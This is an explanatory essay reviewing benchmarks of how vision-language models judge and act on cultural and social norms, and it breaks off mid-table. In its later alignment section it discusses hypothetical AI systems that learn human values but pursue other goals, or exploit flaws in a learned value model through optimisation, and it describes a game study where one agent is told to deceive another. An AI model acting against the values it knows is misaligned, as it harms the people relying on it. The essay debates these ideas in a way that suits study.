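Drivers can look up what a road sign means, and a road authority decides where it stands. Mostly, no such authority sets the conventions for gifts, greetings and table manners, which people learn by growing up somewhere. Suppose a guest at a celebration in Japan brings a ceramic plate decorated with four koi. The gift is likely to offend because one Japanese word for four, *shi*, sounds like the word for death. A plate with three koi would mean nothing in particular. A classifier could count the fish correctly on both plates and still miss that only one is likely to offend the host.

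In *NORMVIZ*, Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2026) used 3,272 pairs of pictures like these, from 16 countries, to test whether VLMs can judge everyday behaviour by local norms. The best of 21 models labelled both pictures correctly in 25.3% of pairs. The researchers conclude that judging behaviour against a norm is harder for the models than seeing it, but their numbers also allow a different interpretation.

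### From written norms to pairs of pictures

The researchers started with 7,463 written norms from three text benchmarks that people had already checked. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, split them into single behaviours and reversed the wording of each one. For example, a rule against anchoring chopsticks in food became a statement that anchoring them is disrespectful. GPT-4o then scored each norm from 0 to 10 for how well a single picture could show it, and the researchers kept those that scored at least 7. Merging duplicates roughly halved the number of remaining norms.

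This filter removed rules such as "remain humble", which a camera can't capture. It also removed the rule that the bride's family gives a tea set, because a picture doesn't show whose family brought it. Many norms depend on who does what to whom, and the filter presumably removed these more often than norms about objects and postures.

For each remaining norm, the researchers used GPT-4o to describe a scene that followed or broke it, and a similar scene with no cultural significance. For example, the first might show chopsticks standing upright in rice, and the second a person reaching for food with them. Google's image generator Imagen 3 used such descriptions to produce the pictures for 65.2% of the final pairs. For another 27.6%, Gemini 2.0 Flash edited one detail of a generated picture, such as the colour of an envelope. The remaining 7.2% are existing web images, which the researchers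 found by searching sites with each country's domain, such as ".in" for India.

The researchers then sent 8,456 candidate pairs to 212 paid annotators from the countries in question. To qualify, an annotator had to label both pictures correctly in at least four of five unambiguous pairs. Three annotators rated how well the pictures in each candidate pair matched their descriptions, labelled each picture, and checked that both concerned the same norm. They could choose a different label from the one GPT-4o had assigned. The researchers kept a pair if neither picture was a bad match for its description, a majority agreed on the labels, and the two labels differed. Just under 39% of the candidates passed.

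### Why both pictures have to be right

A model receives one picture at a time, with the name of the country, and picks one of three labels: *significant* (the behaviour follows a norm), *offensive* (it breaks one) or *neutral*. Group accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model labels both pictures correctly.

Scoring single pictures would reward a shortcut. A model that has learned to associate chopsticks with etiquette could answer "significant" whenever they appear, and it would often be right without using their position. When pictures are scored in pairs, a model that gives both the same answer always fails. One small model, PaliGemma 2, has a group accuracy of 0%, which must be because it gives the same answer to both pictures in each pair.

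A program that picks among three labels at random gets both pictures right with probability

1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, or about 11.1%

Six of the 21 models fall below this. But it is a low bar, because the labels are not equally common. In 63.7% of the pairs, one picture is significant and the other neutral. A program that tossed a coin between those two labels, and never answered "offensive", could expect

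0.637 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.159, or 15.9%

Twelve of the models score lower than that, and GPT-4o scores about the same, at 16.3%. The three best are Google's Gemini 3 Flash at 25.3%, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL 7B at 23.0% and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at 22.7%. These three clearly get some information from the pictures, though a model with an independent 50% chance of getting each picture right would do about as well.

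The 25.3% result comes from a limited group of models, so it does not establish the limit of what current models can do. Eighteen of the 21 are open models with at most nine billion parameters, and the developers of the other three had released stronger ones by the time the study appeared in September 2026. Larger models did slightly better on the test, but the correlation was weak (r = 0.26), and such a narrow range of sizes is a poor guide to much larger systems.

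### Too little offence, or too much

Yerukola and colleagues report that offensive behaviour gives the models the most trouble. They measure this with the F1 score, which combines precision (how many of the pictures a model calls offensive are offensive) and recall (how many of the offensive pictures it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Three of the strongest models have F1 scores of 58 to 67 out of 100 on significant pictures, but 14 to 54 on offensive ones.

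This comparison is somewhat misleading, because F1 depends on how common a label is. A program that labelled every picture significant would score 56, since 39.1% of the pictures have that label. Labelling every picture offensive would score only 31, since 18.2% are. Against these baselines, Gemini 3 Flash does rather well on offence, with 53.8. Its 66.8 on significance is a smaller improvement.

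The other leading models do poorly on offensive pictures. GPT-5.2 scores 17.9 and Qwen2.5-VL 7B scores 13.8, and both would have scored higher by labelling every picture offensive. If the pictures GPT-5.2 labelled offensive were offensive at least as often as pictures chosen at random, it found at most about 18% of the offensive ones. The same calculation gives at most about 23% for GPT-4o.

*Mind the Gesture* (Yerukola, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study with the same lead author, found the opposite problem. It collected 288 gesture-country pairs, covering 25 gestures and 85 countries. Given a photograph of the gesture and the name of the country, GPT-4o flagged 87% of the offensive cases but correctly cleared only 42% of the inoffensive ones.

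The answer options probably explain part of the reversal. In the gesture test, three of the four options were degrees of offence (hateful, offensive or rude), while NormViz has one such option among three. The material also differs. The researchers chose gestures that are offensive somewhere, and a photograph of an isolated gesture shows little else.

In the gesture study, the researchers also asked the models whether a traveller could use gestures with a harmless meaning in the United States for the same purpose elsewhere. For example, they asked about crossing fingers to wish somebody luck in parts of Vietnam, where the gesture can be deeply offensive to women. GPT-4o gave the wrong answer in 82.8% of such cases. It judged gestures offensive nearly everywhere when the question mentioned offence, but usually approved them when the question mentioned only the harmless purpose, which is how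 a tourist would normally ask.

### Which countries are hard

In NormViz, 17 of the 21 models score below their own average on each of Kenya and India, making them the hardest countries by this measure. Indonesia follows with 16 models. Yerukola and colleagues see a systematic disadvantage for the Global South and non-Western regions, which they attribute to the mix of cultures in the training data.

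The amount of training data only partly explains which countries are hard. Fifteen models score below their own average on pictures from the United States, which should have been easy if training data decided the results. The same number do so on China, Peru and Vietnam. Brazil, Argentina and Egypt are among the easiest countries, along with France.

The American result may have other explanations. The United States has only 92 pairs, compared with Vietnam's 410, so its result is less certain. The test also uses different norms for each country, and one country's norms may be harder to depict than another's. The gesture study is better evidence of an American bias, because it compares how models judge the same gesture in different countries. In that study, Llama 3.2 11B Vision, an open model from Meta, was right in 65% of the American cases and 48.3% of the others.

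### A description instead of the picture

A model that misjudges the plate of koi may have miscounted the fish, or it may have counted four but lacked the information that this number matters. To separate these failures, Yerukola and colleagues repeated the test with written descriptions, such as "A pair of chopsticks standing upright in a bowl of rice", first together with the picture and then alone. The table gives group accuracy in per cent for some of the models.

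| Model | Picture | Picture and description | Description only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.3 | 32.7 | 40.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 22.7 | 37.8 | 45.3 |
| GPT-4o | 16.3 | 23.5 | 37.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 23.0 | 30.8 | 32.7 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 19.6 | 28.1 | 40.2 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 1B | 13.8 | 19.7 | 2.7 |
| Average of the top 12 | 18.5 | 27.5 | 32.4 |

The authors infer three barriers from these results. Adding a description helps, so the models must have trouble seeing what is in the picture. Removing the picture helps further, so they must also have trouble connecting pictures with what they have learned about cultures from text. Even the best model, given only a description, fails on more than half of the pairs, so the authors call normative reasoning the hardest barrier.

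For GPT-5.2, though, removing the picture doubled the score and more than tripled F1 on offensive behaviour, from 17.9 to 56.5. The description names the behaviour but doesn't state the norm, so GPT-5.2 must already have had the relevant knowledge in many of the cases it got wrong from the picture. In those cases the error arose somewhere in getting from the image to a description of the behaviour.

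A defender of the paper's view can reply that a description both replaces eyesight and selects the detail that matters. A photograph of a dinner contains hundreds of details, and a sentence about upright chopsticks singles out one. People who know the norm notice the chopsticks because they know it. Part of the gain may therefore come from this selection, which depends on cultural knowledge as well as vision.

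The pairs that GPT-5.2 still gets wrong, 54.7% of the total, are harder to interpret than the paper suggests. The descriptions are the prompts that the researchers used to generate or find the pictures, but an image generator doesn't always follow its prompt, and the rules for keeping a pair allowed partial matches. The annotators labelled the pictures, not the descriptions, so a model could judge a description sensibly and still get the official label wrong. The labels also overlap. Upright chopsticks in rice are offensive because they are culturally significant, and everyday politeness could reasonably count as either significant or neutral. Some failures must come from these problems, though nobody has measured how many.

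In an experiment reported in the study's appendix, the researchers trained two models on new pictures of the same norms that appear in the test. Group accuracy was only slightly higher than after training on other norms, at 23.9% instead of 23.2% for the smaller model and 26.7% instead of 24.5% for the larger. They conclude that a lack of information about particular norms is not what limits this kind of training. This is hard to reconcile with their statement elsewhere that the models lack the cultural knowledge to judge the behaviour. Perhaps the training was a poor way to teach facts.

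The results support a weaker claim than the paper's. Many errors disappear when words replace the picture, but many remain, and the experiment can't show how many of those are errors of normative reasoning. A clearer test would give the models the picture together with the relevant norm.

### When a picture gets in the way

Distraction may explain why a picture makes a correct description less useful. *Vision Language Models are Confused Tourists* (2026) reports that accuracy on cultural questions drops sharply when an image contains misleading geographical cues, and that the models' attention shifts towards those cues. A generated picture of a Japanese dinner may likewise contain lanterns and kimonos that have nothing to do with the chopsticks.

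*BLEnD-Vis* (2025) finds that visual cues often help models with cultural questions, although models' answers to text and to images are often inconsistent. Some small models also depend on having an image. DeepSeek-VL2 1B fell to 2.7% without one, probably more because it failed to handle the format than because of anything to do with culture.

Wang, Leiter and colleagues (2026), in *ValueGround*, come closer to separating how well a model recognises what a picture shows from how well it judges it. They took 224 questions about attitudes from the World Values Survey and turned two opposing answers to each into a pair of pictures. A model had to choose the picture that better matched the prevailing attitude in a given country. Six models averaged 72.8% with written answers but 62.6% with pictures, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy with pictures remained lower even when the models could correctly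 match each picture to its written answer, so a model can identify what both pictures show and give the right answer in words but still choose the wrong picture.

This fits the second of the three barriers in NormViz, the link between pictures and cultural knowledge. The tasks aren't identical, however, because when the models matched pictures to answers, the written answers indicated what to look for.

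### Giving the model the norm, or the cue

Varimalla, Xu and colleagues (2025) did tell the models the norm in *VIDEONORMS*. They cut 15-second clips from four American and four Chinese television series, including *Friends* and *The Office*. Each model received a clip, its transcript and a norm, such as one about greetings, and had to decide whether the characters followed or broke it.

The best F1 scores, averaged over the two labels, were 71.5 for American clips and 64.9 for Chinese ones. A program that always answered that the characters kept the norm would score about 39 and 45. The task seems hard even when the norm is supplied, which gives some support to the view that applying norms is hard in itself. But a 15-second scene is also hard to follow, so the errors could also come from perception.

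When the characters kept the norm, the models' odds of answering correctly were 57% higher for American clips than for Chinese ones. The researchers found no such difference when the characters broke the norm, though they had fewer examples of this.

Unlike in NormViz, pictures helped. InternVL3.5 8B, the only model tested this way, scored 42.5 on Chinese clips with only the transcript, 61.5 with only the video and 56.4 with both. On American clips, it scored 69.4 with only the transcript and 71.5 with both. The two studies are consistent on this point because they used different kinds of text. A NormViz description includes the behaviour, but a transcript contains only what people said, so it leaves out silent actions such as bowing.

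In *VIBE*, Chakraborty, Caplan and Goldwasser (2025) told the model about a visual cue, such as a smile, that human annotators had confirmed was in the video, so the model did not have to detect it. The model then chose between two interpretations of the cue. In one clip, a man smiles with tears in his eyes while a woman in a hospital gown pats his leg. A model that described the scene recognised the smile but interpreted it as joy.

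People chose the right interpretation 92.5% of the time on this test, and the best model, GPT-4o mini, did so 75.3% of the time. Each question pairs an interpretation that a VLM wrote with an altered one. GPT-4o mini scored at least 90% when the original was right, but between 17% and 31% when it was wrong. These figures imply that the original was right in about three quarters of the questions, so a program that always chose it would also score about 75%. The models seem to have picked the interpretation that a VLM would typically write, making little use of the rest of the scene.

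A sad smile has what Panofsky called expressional meaning, which an onlooker can grasp without knowing local customs. The meaning of a plate of four koi, by contrast, depends on convention. VIBE therefore can't show what models know about conventions, but it does show that a model can misread a cue because of what surrounds it, even when the cue is clearly visible or given in writing.

### What training improved

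Yerukola and colleagues also tried to teach models to do better. They took norms from CANDLE, a large collection of cultural statements from the web, and removed any that matched the test. From the rest they generated about 64,000 pictures. For each picture, GPT-4o wrote an explanation of what it shows and how it relates to the norm. The models learned to write such an explanation before giving their label.

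Group accuracy rose from 14.9% to 27.7% for Qwen3-VL 4B and from 19.6% to 26.7% for the 8B version. The 4B model overtook Gemini 3 Flash but still failed on more than 70% of the pairs.

Most of the smaller model's improvement came from neutral pictures, where F1 rose from 41.3 to 62.6. On significant pictures it barely changed, from 59.7 to 60.5. On offensive pictures it more than doubled, from 12.1 to 29.8, but this is still slightly below the 31 a program would get by calling every picture offensive. The most successful training set happened to contain the labels in roughly the same proportions as the test. With an even mix and half as many pictures, the 4B model still reached 23.2%, so a large part of the gain doesn't depend on those proportions.

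The gains were largest in South Asia, South-East Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, at 15 to 25 percentage points. Performance on Argentina, one of the easiest countries before training, fell by 11.5 points. The paper does not explain this drop, and the average gain does not help users in Argentina.

In *Multimodal Cultural Safety*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) report much larger gains from training on a related problem. In their test, a user might show a picture of wine glasses and ask where to buy "those" as a gift for a colleague in Iran, where alcohol is illegal. The problem is apparent only when the picture and the question are taken together. Training raised the share of GPT-4o's answers that showed awareness of the norm from 20.29% to 80.43%.

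Every question that Qiu and colleagues wrote contains a hidden possible violation, so a model that looks for violations everywhere will do well on their test. NormViz penalises that habit because a large share of its pictures are neutral. A useful assistant has to warn about the wine glasses but not object to the plate with three koi.

Training and testing on generated pictures is another weakness. Only 7.2% of the NormViz pairs are images from the web, and these are the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash has an average F1 of 58.4 on generated pictures, 52.6 on edited ones and 37.0 on web images. Training improved Qwen3-VL 4B on web images too, but only from 28.2 to 36.4. A home camera would produce pictures more like the web images, so the overall scores probably overstate how well the models would do there.

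### Whose judgement the labels record

Every label in NormViz applies to a whole country. For India, each picture has a single label, whatever the region, religion or age of the people in it. The authors acknowledge this and call countries a practical starting point. Recruiting annotators from each country improved on the gesture study, which grouped annotators by region, so someone from a neighbouring country could judge a gesture for Vietnam.

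The annotators also disagreed, and the final test doesn't show how much. Two of the three annotators' votes decided each label. In the worst case, a different annotator dissented on each picture of a pair, so only one of the three agreed with both official labels. Agreement was presumably much better on most pairs. But the authors report no score for people taking the finished test, so it is unclear how far below 100% a well-informed person would score.

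In the television study, Varimalla and colleagues asked annotators to correct norms that a Gemini model had proposed. All three annotators agreed on 54.0% of the American items but on only 14.2% of the Chinese ones, and the Chinese annotators changed roughly twice as much as the American ones. When annotators agreed on which norm was at stake, they also agreed fairly well on whether the characters had kept it, so most of the disagreement was apparently about which norm applied. A NormViz label settles that question before the test begins.

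In the gesture study, five people judged each gesture. Yerukola and colleagues counted it as offensive if at least three found it hateful, offensive or rude, or if even one called it hateful. They chose this rule over a majority vote because the "hateful" label can reveal possible harm to a specific group, and few gestures received it more than once. However, the rule also means that one eccentric judgement can cause a harmless gesture to be counted as offensive. Both this rule and a majority vote are defensible, and a model's score depends on which one the researchers choose.

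Somebody choosing a gift may find it useful to know that people in a country disagree about it. A model could then suggest a safer plate without claiming that four koi would offend everyone. The discarded pairs could help to test this, at least those where the annotators disagreed about the label rather than the picture quality.

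## From judging a scene to choosing an action

In *Reading Books is Great, But Not if You Are Driving!* (2023), Seungju Han and colleagues introduced a test called NormLens. They paired pictures with everyday actions and asked people whether each action would be wrong, acceptable or impossible in the scene. They collected about 10,000 judgements, with explanations, on some 2,000 situations. The leading models of the time often gave different verdicts and reasons from people.

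Norms like these are defeasible, meaning that they hold by default, but a further fact can defeat one in a particular case without showing that the rule was false. In deductive logic, if premises Γ entail a conclusion φ, then Γ together with any extra premise ψ still entails φ. With a defeasible norm, one extra fact can remove the conclusion and another can restore it. For example, a woman may read a book, but not at the wheel of a car, unless the car is parked. Nobody could list all such exceptions in advance, so a model has to detect the relevant one in the scene.

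More recent models judge simple norms well. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) tested models on five norms, and GPT-4o was right in 98.75% of cases from text and 92.5% from images. The models did worse on metanorms, which are norms about enforcing other norms.

A machine that acts has to choose what to do as well as judge what others have done, but researchers have studied choosing much less than judging. *The Social Gaze of LLMs* (Liu, Rabbani and colleagues, 2025) reviews 176 studies of systems that use language models to interpret human behaviour. All the studies dealt with perceiving social cues and 95% with reasoning about them, but only 41.8% with interaction.

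### Five options on a muddy path

*EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) moved closer to action by using first-person video, which shows roughly what the person who has to act sees. Its test has 1,853 questions about 1,077 videos. In one video, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud. Helping would be cooperative, but keeping a distance would be safer. The official answer is to get to dry ground first.

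For each question, the model picks the most appropriate of five next actions, picks the best of five justifications, and marks all the actions that would be sensible. The researchers sort the norms into seven categories: safety, privacy, proxemics (how close to stand), politeness, cooperation, coordination, and communication. Communication includes making one's movements easy for others to read. In many questions, two categories conflict, as in the mud example.

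For each clip, a VLM wrote one correct action and three wrong ones, and gave a justification for every action. It made the wrong actions tempting by changing details of the situation, so that they would have suited a slightly different scene. The fifth option is "None". The researchers then removed questions that a model could answer without the video, and two people checked each remaining question.

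The table gives results in per cent. The last column measures overlap, which is the number of options that both the model and the answer key mark as sensible, divided by the number that at least one of them marks as sensible.

| | Action and justification | Action | Sensible options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.7 | 58.9 | 56.7 |
| o4-mini | 50.0 | 60.2 | 52.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 41.5 | 48.3 | 62.8 |
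| GPT-4o | 39.8 | 45.1 | 59.6 |
| Best fixed answer | 25.3 | 25.3 | 40.5 |
| People | 92.4 | 92.4 | 85.1 |

Qwen2.5-VL was better than Gemini 2.5 Flash at identifying acceptable actions but worse at choosing the best one. A machine that has to act needs both abilities, and a score for one does not reliably predict the other.

In EgoNormia, replacing the video with a written description lowered GPT-4o's score from 39.8% to 21.0%. In NormViz, by contrast, Yerukola and colleagues report that adding descriptions raised the score of one model, Molmo 2 8B, from 5.0% to 30.1%. The likely reason is that NormViz descriptions single out the detail that matters, whereas in EgoNormia, Gemini 1.5 Flash described the whole scene with no indication of which detail the question would depend on.

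### What kind of mistake

To find out why models fail, Rezaei and colleagues read the written reasoning of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 100 questions. They attribute more than 70% of the errors to reasoning about norms and less than 25% to perception. In the reasoning errors, the models either misjudged what was sensible or prioritised the wrong norm.

The line between failures of perception and failures of normative reasoning is blurred. In one of the paper's examples, Gemini 1.5 Pro mistook a scene for a leg-press exercise and chose to help with the lift. In another, o3-mini, working from a text description, chose to hold a railing that was not there. Both models misunderstood the scene but reasoned sensibly from that misunderstanding. The paper counts misinterpreting a situation as a failure of normative reasoning, so its figure for perception leaves out some errors that most people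 would call not seeing what is going on. A model's written reasoning may also omit what determined its answer.

Priority errors made up a larger share of mistakes for Gemini 2.5 Flash than for GPT-4o, and a larger share still for people. The researchers suggest that more capable models struggle more with deciding which norm takes precedence. But the share can grow even when the number of priority errors falls. If one model makes 60 mistakes, 12 of them about priority, and a better one makes 20, 8 of them about priority, the share doubles from 20% to 40%. A simpler reading is that conflicts between norms are the hardest part, so errors about them are the last to disappear.

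Giving GPT-4o the five most similar cases from the data set raised its score on new questions from 39.8% to 49.2%, while randomly chosen cases raised it only to 41.3%. With the similar cases, its score for marking sensible options fell slightly, from 59.6% to 56.2%. The similar cases seem to have helped it find the best action but not identify what else would be acceptable.

All the annotators were from the United States, so the 92.4% for people shows how well people can reproduce an American consensus.

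### The action that somebody else is taking

Newer scores on EgoNormia are scarce. *EgoGapBench* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash chose the right action in 66.9% of 543 EgoNormia questions, selected to show another person doing something. GPT-4o scored 56.7% on the same questions, well above its 45.1% on the full test, so they were probably easier than average, which would make Gemini's progress smaller than it appears.

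Jung and colleagues then replaced the option "none of the above" with what the other person in the video was doing. Gemini's accuracy fell to 32.4%, and it picked the new option 51.6% of the time. Using an action from an unrelated video instead did little harm to accuracy, which was 62.6%. The model apparently tended to pick an action shown in the video, regardless of who performed it.

Some of these answers may have been defensible, because copying others is often sensible. To rule this out, the researchers built a test of 1,000 questions about roles that only one person can fill. In a baseball scene viewed from behind home plate, for example, the model should act as the umpire. Qwen3.5 chose to hold the bat ready, though the picture already contained a batter. GPT-5.4 answered 66.1% of the questions correctly, but only 50.9% of those where the right answer was to do something rather than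 watch or wait. A person who answered 200 of the questions scored 94.5%.

This is a failure on the third of the five questions, whether a rule binds *me*. The picture contains everything needed to describe the game correctly, but the rules of baseball require different things of the batter and the umpire. Training on ordinary first-person video lowered the average score of five open models from 29.9% to 18.2%. Jung and colleagues suggest that such video usually shows the camera wearer's hands, so a model can learn to get the answer from the hands without working out whose position it is in.

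### Without a menu

Multiple-choice tests also make the task easier, because the right action is already among the options. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) object in *NoRA* that such tests still measure whether a model can judge an action, not whether it can come up with one. They also dispute some of EgoNormia's labels. For a clip of somebody mowing a lawn, the official answer is about cleaning up later, but their annotators would continue the current strip and slow down near an edge.

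In their own test, 12 VLMs watch about five seconds of video and propose what to do next, giving the visible facts and the reasons that support it. Several actions can be right in the same scene, as long as no stronger consideration defeats the reasons for them. Annotators listed 3.34 acceptable actions per clip on average. The main score is a geometric mean,

R = (A × F × S)^(1/3)

where A measures how well the proposed actions match the annotators' actions, F does the same for visible facts, and S measures whether the facts and reasons support the right actions. A model that scores zero on any of the three gets zero overall.

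GPT-5.2 scored highest, at 0.385. Most models did best on facts and worst on actions. They could often identify what was in the scene but listed few of the things a reasonable person might do there.

A comparison with people shows that a sensible action can score badly because nobody had listed it, so the low scores don't mean that the models mostly behave unreasonably. When three people each proposed an action for 30 of the clips, their actions matched the annotators' at an average of 0.257. The models, when asked simply what they would do, scored between 0.281 and 0.386 on the full set. Li and colleagues warn against treating this as a contest between people and machines, since the conditions differed.

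NoRA also stops at words. The model says what it would do, and nothing moves.

### Two agents and two boxes

In *Belief Without Behavior*, Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf (2026) had models control bodies in a simulated room. One character, Marie, knows which of two boxes contains a treasure. The other, called the participant, doesn't. They take turns for ten rounds, moving, turning and changing their facial expressions, and in rounds 3, 6 and 9 the participant may ask Marie a question. At the end, the simulation opens the box that the participant came closer to.

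Marie is supposed to help in half of the trials and hinder in the other half. The researchers also vary her theory of mind, her ability to consider what others believe. At the lower level she acts on her own preferences, so even a hostile Marie walks towards the treasure and reveals where it is. At the higher level she considers what the participant will infer, so a hostile Marie should mislead him. Each model played 50 trials in each of the four conditions, or 200 in all.

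The cooperative version resembles Lewis's signalling game, and it needs a sender who signals clearly and a receiver who responds.

Yan and colleagues tested 11 VLMs, a text-only model and a reference system of their own, though the paper's conclusion speaks of 16 models. None of the 11 did significantly better than chance in any condition. They failed at two points:

- *Producing a signal.* Most models in Marie's role did not move and look consistently towards either box. Some hardly moved at all.
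- *Acting on a signal.* InternVL3.5 14B moved and looked clearly towards the treasure when it was supposed to help, but the participant's choice had almost no connection with what Marie did. Many models chose according to a fixed preference for one side of the room.

Some of the recorded trials clearly show the gap between stating and doing. In one, Marie writes in her reasoning that she might move slightly towards the light brown box as a hint. That box is on her left, but she issues the command "right forward". In another, she correctly tells the participant where the treasure is, and he acknowledges it but then steps towards the wrong box.

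The researchers also replaced the camera image with a blank one for two models. MiniCPM-V 4.5 behaved much as before. InternVL3.5 8B signalled better in the simpler cooperative condition, where its movement score rose from 0.04 to 0.56 on a scale from −1 to 1. Yan and colleagues infer that the picture had distracted it. But the models also received the positions and orientations of both characters and both boxes as text, so the picture added little information about location. A model might rely more on the picture if the text did not provide these details.

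The reference system, PCM-LLM, passed at both points, producing the expected outcome in 70% to 92% of trials, depending on the condition. A language model handles the conversation, while a separate module tracks what each character believes and wants and selects the movements. Yan and colleagues conclude that an explicit link between belief and action may be enough for tasks like this. The system shows that the game is playable, but the same team built both the system and the test, and specified the structure of the system's reasoning about other minds by hand. When the researchers trained two InternVL models to imitate PCM-LLM's individual actions, both got worse at cooperating.

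The VLMs were small, with at most 15 billion parameters, and no people played the game for comparison. The instructions were also awkward. One model interpreted a preference of "50%" towards the participant as neutral, when the designers meant it as moderately positive, and a person could easily have done the same. In the condition where Marie should deceive, a trial counts as a success only if the participant ends up at the wrong box, so a participant who wisely distrusted her would lower the score. The study is good evidence that fluent statements about beliefs don't guarantee suitable behaviour in these models, but weak evidence about larger ones.

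### Faces and human values

Writers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want, have argued about a more general version of this gap. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace considered the worry that a machine might learn human values with something essential missing. She compared values with human faces, which are also complicated. Nobody has written down exactly what makes a face, yet models trained on photographs produce convincing ones without leaving out the nose. She suggested that machines may be able to learn human values just as well.

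The worry goes back at least to an exchange between Bill Hibbard and Eliezer Yudkowsky in the 2000s. Hibbard proposed training machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then making human happiness their goal. Yudkowsky objected that a sufficiently powerful machine might fill the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that such a machine would recognise expressions better than people do and would not be fooled by smiley faces.

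The models in Grace's example generate faces, so the reply that recognising is not generating is unconvincing. A better version is about searching for images. Some face generators train together with a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell real photographs from generated ones. A computer could search for the image that the discriminator rates most face-like, and the critics predict that the result would look strange and inhuman.

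Searching for the highest-scoring option finds mistakes that ordinary use would miss. Suppose a face detector scores one random image in a million higher than any real face, even though the image contains no face. The chance of finding such a mistake in a thousand random images is about 0.1%. A search through ten million will find about ten, and it will return one of them instead of a face. Likewise, a model of human values could be right about nearly every situation people encounter and still give its highest score to a plan that nobody would want.

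Grace's defenders answer that her point was that the learned model leaves nothing important out, not that face detectors could withstand such a search. On this view, much depends on how a machine uses its model of values. A machine that does what people typically do resembles the face generator, which makes her analogy encouraging, while one that looks for the highest-scoring plan resembles the search. EgoNormia can't settle this, because a model choosing among five options that people have checked has hardly any room to search.

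### Knowing a norm and being moved by it

The other main reply is that learning human values is easier than making a machine pursue them. A capable machine will learn what people value, just as it will learn chemistry, because the knowledge helps it predict what will happen, but it may still pursue something else. Rob Bensinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this point in the title of a 2013 essay, *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*.

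Critics reply that this was not always the position. In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky described the real problem as communication, because no training examples could fully convey the boundaries of a category such as "good". If labelled examples now convey such categories better than he expected, developers may be able to use what a model has learned as its goal. Others think this comes too late to help, because a machine might understand "good" well enough only once it is so capable that its developers can no longer change its goals.

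Among people, the difference between knowing a norm and following it is familiar. A driver who passed the theory test can still speed, and may know the limit precisely because he is watching for the police. Good behaviour alone doesn't prove that somebody is following a norm either, since a driver stuck in a traffic jam also keeps to the limit. An agent follows a norm if the norm makes a difference to what it does. In symbols, for an action a, a scene s and two possible norms n and n′,

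P(a | s, n) ≠ P(a | s, n′)

and the change has to be in the direction that the norm requires. To test this, an experimenter would keep the scene the same, tell the machine that a different norm is in force, and observe what it does rather than what it says.

A machine can fail this test without being indifferent to the norm. The model that went right had suitably planned to go left but issued the wrong command, and as far as anyone can tell it was not pursuing some other goal. So the experiments in this section are mostly evidence of a lack of skill, and they do little to support the claim that machines will know human values and not care. The cause hardly matters to a passenger, but it matters to an engineer because better spatial reasoning would help with a lack of skill and not with indifference.

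### Where the analogy with faces breaks down

Grace's analogy is weaker for conventions than for values in general. Whether a photograph shows a face depends on what is in the photograph, so enough photographs contain nearly everything about how faces look, and anyone can check a generated face by looking at it. A convention is only partly visible, as the example of the two societies with identical octagons showed.

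The choice of action is also harder to check than the contents of a scene. When two annotators worked independently on the same NoRA clips, their agreement was 0.82 on the visible facts but only 0.61 on which action to choose. Conventions can also change in a way that visual categories such as faces don't. A country can switch the side of the road it drives on overnight, leaving millions of old photographs that show cars on what is now the wrong side.

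Mixing examples also has different effects in image generation and in driving. A generator that blends two faces produces a third face, which is acceptable even though it belongs to no real person. A car that blended keeping left with keeping right would drive down the middle of the road. A model of conventions has to establish which one applies in a particular place, and being approximately right about all of them is not enough.

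Grace's optimism may still be justified, because machines can learn from more than still pictures. People write about their conventions, and they also slow down, wait, give way and sound their horns at those who don't. A fair version of her argument would have to include both the writing and the behaviour as training data. It would then depend on how much of a rule a machine can learn from watching people obey it.

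## Learning a rule by watching others obey it

Children follow many conventions long before they can read, and psychologists have tested how early this starts and how little evidence children need to learn a convention. A child who copies an adult may only have noticed what people usually do, without knowing that there is a rule. If she objects when somebody does it differently, that is better evidence that she thinks there is a right way to do it.

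Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *The Sources of Normativity*, invented games for this purpose. In one, called "daxing", a player uses a bat to push a building block across a Styrofoam board until it falls into a gutter. An adult showed a child this action, and also tilted the board to make the block slide down, but treated that as a mistake. After the child's turn, a puppet called Max said he was going to dax, and tilted the board. In the control condition, the adult presented both actions as equally good and named neither, and Max said only that he would show the child something.

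The researchers tested 24 two-year-olds and 24 three-year-olds, each in both conditions. The three-year-olds used normative language, such as "It does not go like this!", more often when tilting was a mistake, but the two-year-olds did not reliably do so. If orders such as "Take the stick!" also count as protest, children protested more in the game condition, with no clear difference between the ages.

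In a second experiment, every child learned a game called daxing, which used building blocks. Max then always built with the blocks, after announcing either that he would dax too or that he would not dax but build. The three-year-olds protested far more when he had said he would dax. The t statistic, which is the average difference divided by its standard error, was 4.73 for normative protest and 7.40 when orders were also counted. Values above about 2.1 are unlikely to be due to chance. For two-year-olds, who played a simpler game, it was 2.63 with orders included.

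A photograph of Max with his blocks would look the same in both conditions. His announcement changed the context, the C in "X counts as Y in C", and the children needed only that one sentence to follow the change.

*Developing an understanding of social norms and games* objects that the rules that define a game are not social norms, so such experiments show little about how children learn norms. The objection is fair for conclusions about sharing or kindness, but it matters less for road signs, which, like the pieces in a game, have their status only because a rule gives it to them.

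### One action and a pile of rubbish

The adults in those experiments taught the children how to play, but Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016) left out the teaching in *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*. An adult rummaged in a bag, took out an object and something to use as a tool, laughed in surprise, and moved the object with the tool, apparently making up the action on the spot. A puppet later moved the same object in a different way.

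Some children saw the adult perform the action for their benefit. Others happened to see a stranger at the next table do it, either deliberately or by accident while saying "Oops!" In a second experiment, the objects were rubbish, such as a damaged snail shell or crumpled paper, and came out of a trash bag. Each experiment had 48 three-year-olds, 16 per condition. The table shows the average number of trials, out of four, in which a child protested at the puppet.

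| | Shown to the child | Deliberate, seen by chance | Accidental |
|---|---|---|---|
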